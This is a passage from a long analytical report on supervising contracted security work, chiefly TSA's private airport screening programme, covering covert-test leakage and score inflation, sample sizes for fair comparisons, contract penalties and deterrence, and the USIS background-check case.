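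Knowing about incidents was not enough for effective supervision either. After the broadcast, the Home Office and G4S counted 84 incidents in the footage. They already knew about most of the uses of force, yet the Home Office judged that the contract required reports for only four of the 84. It found no material breach and saw no need to try to end the contract. Its monitors had been checking performance against a document that left out much of what mattered to detainees.

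Other people had access to Brook House, and one Home Office manager expected outside monitoring bodies to report on detained people's welfare. According to the Brook House Inquiry's *Over-reliance on external organisations*, these bodies could raise concerns but had no access to the contract and could not impose penalties. The people in each layer of oversight may have been too reassured by the existence of the others.

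### Whether these cases are exceptions

TSA had a reasonable reply to its critics. Hawley told Congress that the agency tested screeners constantly, running more than 70,000 electronic tests a day as well as covert tests using bomb components. Two airports and one recalled message are very little compared with that much testing. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Management of Aviation Security Activities at Jackson-Evers International* (2008) also partly supports the agency. After reviewing the airport at Jackson, Mississippi, and five others, the inspectors wrote that they were "not suggesting that these issues are prevalent across TSA". They also credited TSA with making its internal covert testing harder to compromise.

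In February 2004, TSA colleagues told Jackson's federal screeners the gender and race of covert testers, what weapons they carried and where the weapons were hidden. A TSA spokesman told AviationPros that the information came from Jackson screeners on temporary assignment at two nearby airports, who had seen the testers there. TSA stopped scheduling tests at neighbouring airports close together. An internal TSA review cleared the airport's FSD of any disclosure, but Ervin told Congress that management had been involved. If the spokesman is right, this was gossip among colleagues, which can happen without a shared score or a corrupt supervisor.

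Other parts of TSA's defence were weaker. In its response to the 2009 investigation, the agency claimed that outside offices had tested it for five years without any evidence of employees compromising the tests. This claim is very hard to reconcile with the findings about San Francisco that the Inspector General published in 2006.

The number of known cases is also a poor guide to the actual number, because the known cases came to light through people who chose to speak. A screener revealed the San Francisco case in a letter, and current and former employees took the Jackson allegations to a newspaper. The testers had not noticed either problem. The Inspector General also did not choose the five comparison airports in a way that would show how common tip-offs were. Three were included because many armed officers flew from them, a separate subject of the review.

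Small conspiracies are probably the hardest to find. Suppose each person who knows about a warning has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 64 per cent if 20 people know, but about 14 per cent if only three do. The scheme at San Francisco involved a control room and several checkpoints, yet the screener's letter still took 15 months to arrive. A single official who quietly warned one shift leader could easily go undiscovered.

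Whether people speak up depends partly on what happens to them afterwards. Hawley later agreed that TSA's screeners should be protected by the Whistleblower Protection Act, according to AviationPros' *TSA chief promises to protect screeners*. That Act covers federal employees, so it would not have protected a screener employed by Covenant.

The evidence supports Ervin's view that tip-offs may be part of a pattern at both federal and private airports. It does not show that they are common or that contracting makes them more likely.

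### Evidence that on-site supervision works

The most direct evidence comes from Brook House. Philip Riley, a Home Office official, told the inquiry that if the department had put adequate resources into managing the contract, "I don't think that the abuse would have happened". His statement is more credible because it concedes a failure by his own department. But it is still one official's judgement about what would have happened, and a shortage of resources is easier to admit than indifference.

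Separate Home Office compliance teams now handle all contract monitoring on site, and newer contracts require internal audits as well as self-reporting, according to the UK government's *Government response to the public inquiry into Brook House Immigration Removal Centre*. Using separate teams should protect monitoring time from other duties. The Brook House Inquiry's *The contract to run Brook House* also calls for penalties for inadequate self-reporting. The inquiry had already seen signs of continuing problems with performance management under G4S's successor, Serco, according to its *D.1 Introduction*. The new arrangements have not yet provided good evidence that closer monitoring prevents abuse.

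San Francisco offers some modest evidence in favour of supervision, despite the other failures there. TSA's managers at the airport logged incidents daily, and senior officials reviewed the logs every morning. When the inspectors checked the five apparent breaches from Covenant's journal, they found all five in TSA's daily reports too. The officials on site were therefore recording what happened in the lanes, at least in this small sample. The company's separate journal was also useful, because it gave investigators something to compare with TSA's records. Contractors and government supervisors can keep a check on each other, and a Covenant employee was the first to refuse to continue the warnings.

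None of this shows how much on-site supervision improves screening. A government could find out by randomly varying how often monitors visit similar checkpoints and comparing the checkpoints' results on covert tests. It would need to keep the tests secret from the monitors, who might otherwise warn the screeners and distort the results.

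## Covert tests and performance scores

A covert test is better evidence of whether screeners would find a weapon than any check of records. But covert tests take time and secrecy, so TSA also scores its screeners in several easier ways. The scores cover different parts of the job, so a team can do well on one and badly on another.

### What each score covers

In one kind of test, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener should press a "threat" button. TSA calls this threat image projection (TIP). GAO explained in 2012 that after the screener presses the button, the machine shows whether the threat was fictional, and if it was not, the screener searches the bag. The TIP detection rate is the share of projected images that screeners identify.

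Because the pictures appear during ordinary work, the rate reflects attention as well as skill. But the test ends when the screener presses the button, so someone who spots every picture could still search real bags carelessly. TIP also does not cover pat-downs.

The annual recertification tests cover more of the job. They include X-ray images and role-play exercises in searching a bag, patting someone down or screening a passenger with a disability. An airport's pass rate is the share of these tests that its screeners pass at the first attempt. Screeners know they are being tested, so the rate measures what they can do when they try. A screener who passes recertification but misses a knife the following week may need closer supervision more than another course.

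In 2011 TSA added evaluations of presence, advisement, communication and execution (PACE). Evaluators visit a checkpoint without identifying themselves and score, among other things, whether screeners give full instructions and treat passengers calmly and respectfully. PACE partly measures customer service, though clear instructions may also make screening more reliable.

TSA also sends testers through screening with guns, knives and fake bombs, for two purposes. Compliance tests check whether screeners follow the standard operating procedures. Vulnerability tests look for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the procedures and the machines. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) explains that separate TSA offices ran the two programmes, Security Operations for compliance and Inspection for vulnerabilities, until TSA began merging them in July 2018. In a vulnerability test, a fake bomb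 could get through because the scanner could not detect it, even if every screener followed the manual. Retraining the screeners or changing their employer would not fix that.

A high compliance score also depends on what the testers try. TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 attacks through the lanes for PreCheck, a programme that lets approved low-risk travellers keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. Of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations used in fiscal year 2017, only one involved a PreCheck lane. Security Operations officials told GAO that they relied mainly on professional judgement and wanted to cover the full range of procedures. That is a reasonable aim for a compliance programme, but the resulting score could be high even if screeners were weak against the attacks that worried TSA most.

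After a failed compliance test, the tester records whether the screener lacked knowledge, lacked skill or gave the step too little importance. GAO found that testers chose one of these causes, which the public report does not name, more often than the other two. The testers it interviewed said they chose it by default after ruling out the others. TSA therefore had much the same problem as FPS had with its "human factor" label.

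### When screeners know a test is coming

TSA relied largely on staff at each airport to run the tests for its compliance programme. When a TSA contractor repeated the tests in 2015, the screeners did worse. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reported that TSA concluded its earlier scores had probably been too high, partly because airports had trouble keeping their tests secret.

TSA responded by creating travelling teams from headquarters that run some of the same scenarios as the airport teams. If the two sets of results are close, TSA treats the airport's results as sound. In its 2019 report, GAO compared the two sets using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. The results for checked baggage were close enough to meet TSA's standard. At checkpoints, screeners scored higher on the airport-run tests in all three six-month periods, and the gap was always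 larger than TSA allowed. TSA said the gap was generally shrinking by 2018, but the rates are classified.

GAO's auditors saw some of the likely reasons. At one airport, the TSA official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because the officials always used the same bag. Screeners passed every airport-run test the auditors watched, but failed many of the headquarters-run ones. At both airports, screeners could recognise a test without the kind of tip-off used at San Francisco, where staff passed on testers' descriptions.

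A simple formula shows how much forewarning can distort a score. Suppose screeners know about a share t of the tests and always pass those, and that they detect the item in a fraction d of the rest. Their score will be

t + (1 − t)d.

If t is 0.6 and d is 0.5, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. An airport would then report that its screeners catch 80 per cent of test items, even though they miss half of the items they aren't expecting.

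| True detection rate | Score with no forewarning | Score with 20% of tests forewarned | Score with 60% of tests forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 96% |

Forewarning raises every airport's score, but it raises the lowest scores most, so it also hides differences between airports. If 60 per cent of tests are forewarned, a true gap of 40 points between the best and worst airports in the table shrinks to 16. An airport that detects 80 per cent of test items without forewarning would get the same score as one that detects 50 per cent but has 60 per cent of its tests forewarned, and running more tests would not reveal the difference.

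TSA could estimate t, the share of airport-run tests that leak, by comparing their results with those of headquarters-run tests. If s is the score on airport-run tests and the headquarters teams find the true detection rate d, then t = (s − d)/(1 − d). Scores of 80 and 50 per cent would imply that screeners were forewarned of 60 per cent of the airport's tests. But some of the gap may have other causes. Around 80 airport teams assembled their own fake bombs and test bags, using standard kits for only some of the parts, so their items may have been easier to spot. The headquarters tests can leak too, since the testers notify the FSD and local police before they begin. If they do leak, TSA would overestimate d and underestimate t.

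TSA also reported the inflated scores from the airport-run tests every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending, as a measure of screeners' performance. In October 2018 TSA told that office that it was reviewing the quality of its data and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

Inspection has run its vulnerability tests more carefully since a redesign in 2016. Its testers notify the FSD only just before they start, test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because they assume word will spread. They cannot return to the same airport for a set period. Inspection chooses airports at random so it can draw conclusions about more airports than it visits. For one scenario, it put assembled explosive devices in carry-on bags and ran 280 tests at larger airports.

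### How many tests a fair comparison needs

The 12,000 tests in fiscal year 2017 averaged about 27 for each of the roughly 440 airports TSA regulates. A typical number of tests therefore gives an airport only a rough estimate of its own detection rate.

Suppose screeners find the item in 24 of 30 tests, so p = 0.8 and n = 30. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample, is

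[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. This gives (0.864 ± 0.157)/1.128, or about 63 to 90 per cent. The airport's true rate could plausibly be mediocre or excellent, and a contract official who rewarded the company for beating a target of 75 per cent might well be rewarding luck.

Comparing two groups takes more tests, because both results are uncertain. To distinguish a detection rate of 80 per cent from one of 90 per cent, each group needs about

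[1.96√(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84√(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1)]² / 0.1² ≈ 200 tests.

Here 0.85 is the average of the two rates. The figure assumes the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, so a study of this size would detect a real ten-point gap four times in five. Detecting a gap between 80 and 85 per cent would take about 900 tests in each group. If screeners knew about 60 per cent of the tests and passed all of those, true rates of 80 and 90 per cent would be measured as 92 and 96 per cent, and TSA would need about 550 tests per group to detect the gap.

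TSA could reach these numbers by combining results from several airports. At the average number of tests per airport, 20 SPP airports would supply roughly 550 a year. The actual number would be lower, since many of them are small and TSA runs more tests at large airports. Tests at the same airport also share equipment and managers, so TSA learns less from 200 tests at five airports than from 200 spread over 50. Still, a few years of headquarters-run tests could show whether private and federal screeners differ by a large amount. GAO's 2019 report counted the two workforces together and did not compare them.

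### Comparisons of private and federal screeners

TSA, its consultants and GAO have compared private and federal screeners several times. In the first comparison, completed in April 2004, the consultancy BearingPoint studied the five pilot airports for TSA and concluded that their private screeners performed as well as federal ones or better. Five airports is a small sample, and managers at the largest, San Francisco, were helping screeners pass covert tests at the time, so any covert test results from there would have been worthless.

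In 2007 TSA paid another company, Catapult Consultants, $442,521 for a larger study. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), Catapult compared six SPP airports with six similar airports with federal screeners and with the national averages for their categories. It used four years of data on TIP, recertification, waiting times and customer satisfaction, and found that the SPP airports did as well or better overall.

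Catapult's estimate of how much more SPP airports cost to run depended on its method of comparison. The difference was 17 per cent when it matched airports in pairs, but 9 per cent when it used data from about 450 airports to predict what each SPP airport would cost with federal screeners. One pair was Jackson Hole and Central Illinois Regional Airport, though a Wyoming resort area probably has very different seasons and travellers from a city in Illinois. If the study used the same pairs to compare performance, those results may also have depended on the matching.

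TSA followed with its own study in February 2008. It used five measures of performance in 2007: TIP, recertification, two measures of waiting time, and use of checkpoint capacity. TSA called an airport an average performer if its result was within one standard deviation of the average for its category. Most of the six SPP airports were within that range.

If results follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of airports fall within one standard deviation of the average, so most would count as average whoever ran them. Suppose the average TIP rate in a category is 80 per cent and the standard deviation is eight points. An airport that catches 73 per cent of the images and one that catches 87 per cent would both count as average. TSA could therefore use this method to find an unusually bad company, but could easily miss a difference large enough to matter.

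GAO also criticised TSA for not testing whether the differences were statistically significant, not allowing for airport size or layout, and not explaining its choice of measures. TSA replied that it needed no statistical analysis because there were only five measures. This does not answer the criticism, because the uncertainty comes from the number of tests behind each measure. GAO advised against using the study as the only basis for major decisions.

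GAO's own comparison, published in 2012, covered all 16 airports then in the SPP and used data from fiscal years 2009 to 2011. It compared each airport with the average for its category and with the national average.

| Measure | How SPP airports compared with their category averages |
|---|---|
| Recertification | Above average in most instances |
| Threat images | Above average in about half of instances |
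| PACE, 2011 only | Most of the six airports evaluated were below average |
| Compliance tests | Classified |

The size of the differences is secret, apart from GAO's remark that some airports were slightly above average and others slightly below. The words "most" and "about half" are also imprecise. GAO counted each airport in each year as one instance of recertification, so there could have been up to 48. SPP airports might have been above average in 25 of them or in nearly all.

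The PACE result rests on even less evidence. It covers only one year, when TSA was still establishing a baseline, and only the six SPP airports in the three largest categories. Most of six means at least four, and if each airport had an even chance of being above or below average, four or more would be below it about 34 per cent of the time by luck.

Even so, the PACE result is awkward for the programme's supporters. In GAO's survey of airport operators that had applied to join the SPP, 14 of 26 named customer service as a major actual or potential advantage. PACE comes closer to measuring customer service than the other scores GAO compared, and it was the only published one on which SPP airports mostly did worse. The operators had all chosen to apply, which may have influenced their views, but they may also have valued things PACE did not measure, such as a company's willingness to add staff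 on busy days.

Incentives could explain part of the pattern. In its monthly reviews, TSA compared each SPP company's TIP and recertification results with those of other airports. At San Francisco and Kansas City, companies could earn extra fees based on some of the measures in these reviews. Companies had good reason to prepare their staff for recertification, and that is easier for a manager than keeping screeners alert to threat images all day. Good recertification results and ordinary TIP results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a small, real advantage in training. Outsiders cannot distinguish the two without the figures.

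The data may also have had gaps. GAO checked them in 2012 and judged them reliable enough for summary statistics. But a later GAO audit, quoted by HSToday, found that airports' reports on assessments of X-ray operators were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, because software was incompatible and data did not upload automatically. If those assessments included TIP, as seems likely, the gaps affect all three years of the 2012 comparison. In 2016 GAO recommended that TSA require complete data from airports and analyse the data nationally.

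### Why the employer may not explain the differences

GAO declined to attribute the differences it found in 2012 entirely to who employed the screeners. TSA officials and other specialists had told it that checkpoint layout, airline schedules, the season and the type of traveller all affect performance. Near a tourist destination, for example, more passengers fly rarely and forget which items they cannot carry, so screeners search more bags and the queue gets longer, whether the screeners work for TSA or a contractor. Different models of X-ray machine can also affect TIP results.

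Comparing airports within a category solves part of this problem, because San Francisco is not compared with a small airport in Montana, but it does not account for why airports joined. Managers at three of the six SPP airports that GAO visited for its 2009 report said they had applied because TSA was short of screeners. One FSD later told GAO that before an airport in an expensive area joined the programme, TSA had struggled to hire local people and had flown in staff from elsewhere. If such places are harder to staff, a private company that only matched the category average there might be doing better than TSA would have done. The comparison could also be biased in the companies' favour, because a company bidding for work may prefer airports where it expects to succeed.

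A better design would follow the same airports before and after they switched, and compare the changes with those at similar airports that did not switch. This would control for any fixed differences between the airports. It would work especially well where most screeners kept their jobs. TSA would still need enough covert tests at each airport, and the months around the switch might be unusually disorderly.

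This problem matters legally because, before TSA signs an SPP contract, its head must certify to Congress that the company will provide screening at least as good as federal employees would. Yet the Department of Homeland Security told GAO in 2012 that it was difficult to identify definite differences between the two workforces, and that TSA did not expect to do so when deciding on applications. TSA officials also said they wanted every airport to perform as well as it could, rather than for SPP airports to match the others. Managing airports this way is sensible, but it does not provide the evidence that the certification seems to require.

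TSA agreed to make regular comparisons. Its first annual report on the SPP, released in January 2013, compared SPP airports with others on TIP, recertification and PACE, GAO told Congress a year later. A TSA directive then required staff to verify every year that SPP airports were providing equal or better screening. None of the three measures involves a tester trying to carry a weapon or bomb through a checkpoint, so TSA could do this yearly check without using covert test results, which bear most directly on security.

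Congress also asked for an independent study, which a contractor finished in November 2014. It was meant to cover security, cost, waiting times and customer satisfaction. In 2015, GAO credited the study with recognising how much airports differ, but objected that it drew conclusions about every airport it covered, even though many had no data for the analysis. The contractor disputed some of GAO's criticisms.

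The published comparisons give no good reason to think that private screeners perform much better or much worse than federal ones. Both groups have the same training and procedures, so one would expect similar results. But most of the studies could have missed a moderate difference, and the public results don't include the most important measure, detection in covert tests that were kept secret from screeners.

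### Tests of federal screening in 2015, 2017 and 2025

The best-known results come from 2015, when testers from the department's Inspector General tried to get through airport checkpoints. According to news reports, screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. The published audit doesn't include that figure because the department classifies the results of covert tests.

If the figure is right, bad luck cannot explain it. Treating the tests as a random sample gives a 95 per cent interval for the failure rate of about 88 to 99 per cent. But testers who look for weak points are not a random sample of smugglers, so the rate does not estimate the chance that any concealed weapon would get through. For the same reason, the result does not show that TSA's screeners were worse than FPS's contract guards, who missed about half of the items in quite different tests.

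Screeners may not have been to blame for every failure. The audit cast doubt on the effectiveness of body scanners as well as staff training, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Says TSA Has Improved Security Officer Training*. In June 2015 the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered more training for all screeners and their supervisors. That could help screeners who had skipped part of a pat-down, but it could not fix a scanner's failure to raise an alarm.

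The Inspector General tested checkpoints again in 2017, two years later and after a national retraining effort, and still found deficiencies in screeners' performance. GAO's public account gives no failure rate for either year, so it does not show how much screening improved in between.

The public accounts do not include the number of these tests that took place at SPP airports. For the 2015 tests, that number would make little difference to the federal screeners' failure rate. Even if 20 of the 70 tests had been at SPP airports and the private screeners had failed all of them, federal screeners would still have failed 47 of the other 50.

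TSA managed those screeners itself, so direct employment does not guarantee good performance. The tests do not show that private screeners would have done better, because they would have used the same machines and followed the same procedures.

TSA was also slow to correct some of the weaknesses it knew about. In 2015 the agency set up a process to make its offices cooperate on fixing them. The Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses that it had found through covert tests, and by September 2018 none had been formally resolved through the process. In some cases TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should begin the work. GAO attributed the delays to the fact that TSA had not set a deadline for each step.

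A more recent audit met obstacles before it could reach the officials who run screening. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the Inspector General concluded another round of covert checkpoint tests with a classified report on 1 November 2025. The investigators asked whether TSA's scanners could support its decision that year to let passengers keep their shoes on. If they could not, the weakness would affect both private and federal screeners, since both would be following the new rule.

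The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people: three members of Congress, seven department employees, two people in the Inspector General's office and one in the Executive Office of the President. There are good reasons to keep a working method of attack from spreading, but only TSA could change its screening procedures, and nobody from its leadership was on the list. The Inspector General, Joseph Cuffari, said the restriction had kept his office from working properly with TSA on the audit since 18 September 2025. He asked the department to lift it and, by his account, the department did not.

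Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress under oath that all of the audit's recommendations were already in effect. Cuffari wrote to TSA on 4 March 2026 that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this. The department was supposed to say within 90 days whether it agreed with the findings and what it would do about them. CBS News based its account mainly on Cuffari's letters, which congressional staff had received, and the article includes no reply from the department to his complaints. When the article appeared in late March, nearly five months after the audit, the recommendations were still officially "open and unresolved". A new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had just taken office.

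## Penalties, replacement and the expertise a government keeps

When a company's scores are poor, TSA can order it to fix the problem or can replace it. Both powers look strong in the contract, but replacing a company costs the government money and causes disruption, and the company knows this.

### How TSA enforces a screening contract

TSA reviews each SPP company every month. In 2012, according to GAO, the review used ten measures, and TSA set an acceptable quality level for performance that varied by airport. TSA sometimes took this level from the previous year's average for the airport's category. A company could therefore meet its target while getting worse, as long as similar airports were getting worse too.

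A company that falls short may have to take corrective action, and TSA can end its contract. The only corrective actions that GAO described publicly concerned the protection of sensitive security information. TSA could also reward companies for good work at San Francisco and Kansas City with extra fees, which it calculated every six months.

TSA kept the results of its monthly reviews on paper and did not transfer them to a system that would show trends, though it planned to introduce an electronic system in 2013. TSA's statutory power to end a contract depends on repeated failures, and an official reading separate paper reports may not notice a pattern. TSA also reviewed seven Montana airports together because they shared one contract, so good results at six could hide bad results at the seventh.

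TSA can drop a company more easily by declining to extend its contract than by proving repeated failure. The new San Francisco contract, described in GAO's *Covenant Aviation Security LLC* (2026), has a six-month transition, four one-year options and a final six-month option. The government generally doesn't have to take up an option, so TSA can let the contract lapse after any of those years.

Poor work can also hurt a company when it bids elsewhere. In the San Francisco competition, TSA looked at each bidder's similar contracts from the previous three years and at the ratings federal officials had given the bidder. A company that screened badly at Rochester could therefore lose its bid for the much larger San Francisco contract.

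### How companies have lost SPP contracts

There seems to be no public record of TSA ending an SPP contract because of poor screening. Two contracts ended because airlines stopped serving a heliport in Manhattan and an airport in Gallup, New Mexico. The companies at the two largest SPP airports lost their contracts through ordinary competition.

At Kansas City, TSA invited bids in April 2010 and chose a new company over Firstline, which had screened there since 2002. Firstline challenged the decision. In 2015 GAO reported that TSA had made its final award in February 2014 and that a federal court had upheld it that November. TSA then had to negotiate the handover with both companies. Firstline apparently kept the work for more than four years after TSA asked for bids.

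Replacing the screening company at San Francisco's airport is taking almost two years. TSA invited bids in December 2024 and chose VMD in September 2025. GAO, which also hears disputes over federal contracts, rejected Covenant's protest in February 2026, and VMD is due to take over in December.

Price decided the San Francisco competition. TSA estimated that federal screening would cost $868.3 million over the life of the contract. Covenant bid $827.2 million and VMD bid $803.2 million. Both received the highest possible rating on every factor other than price. The evaluators thought Covenant's proposal slightly better in two areas, but not by enough to justify paying another $23.9 million, or 2.9 per cent.

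Covenant argued that VMD's experience was at much smaller airports. VMD's largest comparable contract, at Kansas City, was worth about $131 million. TSA answered that only Covenant had screened at an SPP airport the size of San Francisco, so no rival could have shown equal experience. GAO accepted this and added that agencies do not have to give a current contractor extra credit. TSA's approach kept the competition open, since strictly requiring experience at that scale would have guaranteed Covenant the contract indefinitely.

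However, the result may weaken the incentive to screen exceptionally well. If two companies can both reach the top rating, the better one gains little from its extra effort and may lose to a cheaper bid. But this is only one competition, and the evaluators found a small difference in quality, so TSA might well pay more for a larger difference.

Covenant kept its contract after the Inspector General's 2006 report on the warnings at San Francisco. TSA would have found it hard to dismiss the company over a practice that also involved TSA managers. FPS likewise extended the contracts of the seven companies whose guards had expired certificates.

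The lack of dismissals does not show that the penalties are useless. Companies may be screening well because they fear losing their contracts, or TSA may be tolerating poor work because it fears disruption, and either could result in no dismissals.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose a company can save an amount S by cutting a corner, such as leaving a shift short of staff. The chance that the government will find out is p, and the penalty is F. A company that cares only about money will cut the corner if

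S > pF.

If the saving is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the penalty must exceed $10 million to deter the company. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, a penalty above $2 million would be enough.

The type of contract affects S. GAO found that TSA had generally used fixed-price contracts in its recent competitions, whereas some earlier contracts reimbursed the company's costs. Under a fixed price, the company pays for any overrun and keeps whatever it saves, like the contractor in Hart and colleagues' model.

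TSA also does not consider bids above its own cost estimate. In 2015 that estimate left out costs that other federal agencies would bear, such as some retirement benefits. At the 13 airports GAO examined, those costs averaged 9 per cent of the federal total. A low estimate lowers the maximum companies can bid, which may increase the pressure on them to save money later.

The formula assumes that the government always imposes the penalty. If it does so only with probability c after finding a violation, the company will cut the corner when

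S > pcF.

For many companies the largest penalty is the loss of future profit. San Francisco's new contract is worth about $160 million a year, so a company making a 5 per cent profit would earn $8 million annually. The table shows the largest saving that the threat of dismissal would deter a company from seeking, assuming a 10 per cent chance of detection.

| Time left on the contract | Profit at stake | If TSA always dismisses the company | If TSA dismisses it one time in five |
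|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | $32 million | $3.2 million | $640,000 |
| One year | $8 million | $800,000 | $160,000 |

A saving of $1 million would be worth the risk in every case except the one with four years left and certain dismissal. The threat of dismissal weakens as the contract nears its end, but a company that hopes to win the next contract, or has other contracts to protect, has more to lose than the table shows.

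### Why a government may not carry out the threat

It makes sense for the government to dismiss a company only if the improvement in screening outweighs the disruption. If nobody else can run the screening lanes the next morning, the government will probably keep a mediocre company, and a company that expects this has little reason to fear dismissal.

TSA's fallback is its National Deployment Force, a group of federal screeners who travel to airports that need help. GAO noted that these screeners could cost more than contracted ones because TSA pays their daily expenses and temporary housing. The threat of sudden dismissal is weakest for the largest contracts, because the force could probably run a small Montana airport for a few weeks but would find it far harder to replace Covenant's nearly 1,300 employees at San Francisco.

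Competition helps only if several companies can do the work. In 2015 five companies held all the SPP contracts. TSA's list of eligible bidders has since grown to 27 organisations, but only three bid for San Francisco. According to SFGATE, VMD already screens at Kansas City, Atlantic City, Rochester and eight Montana airports, so San Francisco will bring its total to at least 12 of the 20 SPP airports. If TSA discovered a serious fault in VMD's management, it would have trouble replacing the company at all 12 at once.

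Covenant, at least, can still compete. Govly's *Multi-Year IDIQ Award for Nationwide Airport Security Screening Services* (2026), a listing on a contracts website, shows that TSA gave the company a nationwide contract on 1 June 2026, under which TSA may spend up to $5.3 billion. Covenant must still win work at individual airports, but its eligibility makes a future threat to replace VMD somewhat more believable.

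Even a planned replacement goes better if the old company cooperates. Joe Grandov, a screener at San Francisco's airport, told SFGATE that "Covenant doesn't have to help, so they're pretty much not helping." This is one employee's impression, but a company that has lost a contract has little reason to help its rival unless the contract requires or pays for it.

Smaller penalties avoid much of this difficulty. CATSA could stop the contractor at Victoria from billing for certain officers without closing the airport. A government is more likely to deduct money from a monthly payment than to end a contract. The deduction must still be large enough to satisfy the formula, and the fines for understaffing at Brook House were clearly too small.

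### The USIS case

In 2014 the US government had to replace US Investigations Services (USIS), a contractor that did background checks for security clearances and sensitive federal jobs. USIS worked for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, which had created the company in 1996 by privatising its own investigators. By 2013 USIS was doing close to half of OPM's investigations.

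USIS had to review its investigators' reports before sending a case to OPM. In January 2014 the Justice Department filed a civil complaint alleging that the company had skipped this review in at least 665,000 cases between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40 per cent of the total. Employees called the practice "dumping" or "flushing". According to the complaint, USIS skipped the reviews to meet revenue targets, and OPM paid the company $11.7 million in performance awards for 2008 to 2010.

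The 665,000 figure counts cases that USIS allegedly sent without fully reviewing them. It does not mean that investigators failed to conduct the interviews, or that 665,000 people wrongly received clearances. But without the review, neither USIS nor OPM could be confident that the files were complete.

Blake Percival, a USIS manager, took the allegations to court in 2011 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. He said the company had dismissed him for refusing to dump cases. OPM had also noticed that USIS was marking reports as reviewed when computer records showed nobody had opened them. According to the complaint, USIS blamed its software.

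OPM's quality review should have provided a second check, but USIS employees did some of that work under a separate support contract, so they could be reviewing cases their own employer had submitted. In Tirole's model, a company must pay a supervisor to stay silent, whereas USIS already employed some of the reviewers. Even honest reviewers would have had a reason to be lenient with the company that paid them. In February 2014 OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, ordered that only federal employees carry out the final quality review.

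OPM kept using USIS for months after the Justice Department's complaint. In August 2014 the company disclosed a cyberattack that had exposed federal employees' personal information, and OPM suspended its work. In September it decided not to renew the contracts, which ended that month. The timing makes it hard to say how much the alleged fraud contributed to the decision. OPM may have kept USIS for so long partly because it had nobody ready to take over such a large share of the work.

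In August 2015 the Justice Department announced that USIS and its parent, Altegrity, had agreed to settle by giving up at least $30 million that they claimed OPM owed them. The settlement, which did not establish liability, came to about $45 for each disputed case. If the company had skipped reviews to earn all $11.7 million in awards and expected a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have needed to exceed $117 million to deter it. That figure would be lower if USIS earned some of the awards honestly.

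The settlement was only part of the company's losses. Altegrity had filed for bankruptcy in February 2015, after losing the OPM work. The eventual penalty was severe, but the prospect of it had not prevented the alleged conduct. Perhaps managers thought OPM would never find out, or could never do without the company. They may also have cared more about the next quarter's revenue than about the company's survival.

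Losing USIS also slowed the government's investigations, because the remaining companies could not quickly hire and train enough investigators. GAO later reported that the backlog rose from about 190,000 in August 2014 to more than 709,000 in September 2017. The loss of USIS was a major cause, but cyberattacks on OPM and changes to the investigation standards also contributed. The backlog did not fall to about 200,000 until early 2020.

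The government would have done better to divide the work among more companies and keep more federal investigators. Both would have cost money in ordinary years, but they would have given the government a real choice when it first suspected that USIS was skipping reviews.

### How much expertise to keep

In September 2011, shortly after Percival sued, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, had addressed this problem in Policy Letter 11-01, *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*. The letter reserves some work, such as setting policy and awarding contracts, for federal employees. It also defines critical functions as work an agency needs in order to carry out its mission and keep control of its operations.

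Contractors may perform a critical function that the letter does not reserve for federal employees, but the agency must keep enough employees with the training and experience to understand what it requires, manage the work and monitor the contractor. The letter sets no minimum number or percentage. The more important the function, the more capability the agency should keep. Once it has enough, it can choose who does the rest based on cost. An agency that has become too dependent on contractors should consider bringing work back in-house.

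This policy requires more than an official's signature on the contract. An official who has never conducted a background investigation can check that a company delivered 1,000 files, but may not recognise a bad one. OPM gave up some of the independent judgement it needed by letting USIS staff perform its quality reviews.

Airport screening is probably a critical function in this sense, and TSA is in a much stronger position than OPM was. Its own employees do the same job at more than 400 airports, so it has people who know how to search a bag, train a screener and run a checkpoint. It also knows roughly what the work should cost. GAO said in 2015 that TSA prepared cost estimates partly to decide whether to return an SPP airport to federal screeners.

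The letter was still in force when the government began rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation in 2025, but it is unclear whether it will survive the rewrite unchanged. Because it is executive policy, an administration can withdraw it without Congress's approval. The new model text keeps part of the letter's approach by requiring enough qualified overseers, but this requirement is narrower, because an agency could have enough overseers and still be unable to replace the contractor.

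How much expertise TSA keeps depends partly on how far it expands the SPP. Its fiscal year 2027 budget request included $477 million to move screening at all category III and IV airports to private companies. PBS reported that the plan would cut more than 4,000 TSA positions and, by TSA's estimate, save $52 million, or less than $13,000 per position. The TSA officers' union counted 220 affected airports, while House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) put the number at nearly 250 and objected that the plan would waste years of investment in trained staff.

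TSA would still employ most of the country's screeners after such a change, since the largest airports would mostly stay federal. But the National Deployment Force would have far more contracted airports to cover if a company failed, and fewer federal screeners to draw on. Policymakers would need to weigh the $52 million estimate against the cost of maintaining that reserve.

### TSA Gold+

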